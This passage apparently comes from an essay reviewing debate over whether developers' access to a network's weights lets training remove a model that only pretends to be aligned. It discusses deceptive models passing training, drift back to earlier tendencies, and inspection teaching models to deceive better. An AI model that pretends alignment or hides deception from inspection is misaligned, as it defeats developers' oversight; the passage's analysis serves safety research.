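Critics reply that developers can read a network's weights but don't yet understand them well enough to tell what the network will do. Training also uses less information about the model than Belrose and Pope's argument suggests, because it responds to the model's score on the training examples. If an honest model and a pretending one would give the same answers to those examples, they would get the same score. Pretending might use up some of the network's capacity, as Belrose and Pope suggest, but nobody knows whether it would use enough for training to remove the pretense.

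Direct changes don't always work as intended either. Li and colleagues made one misaligned model worse by removing a pattern of activity found in another. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points to evidence that language models resist further training and drift back towards tendencies they acquired earlier from general text. This resistance requires no intention on the model's part, but it means that being able to change every weight doesn't guarantee a lasting change in behaviour.

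Dung and Mai think that better knowledge of a model's internals might reveal deception, but that this "cannot be guaranteed". They also warn that using this knowledge in training could teach a model to deceive more effectively instead of making it honest.

Belrose and Pope have identified a real advantage, and it should grow as researchers learn to interpret more of what they can already read. For now, inspection is too uncertain to replace other safeguards, but it is valuable as an additional layer because it may catch a problem that doesn't show up in the model's answers.
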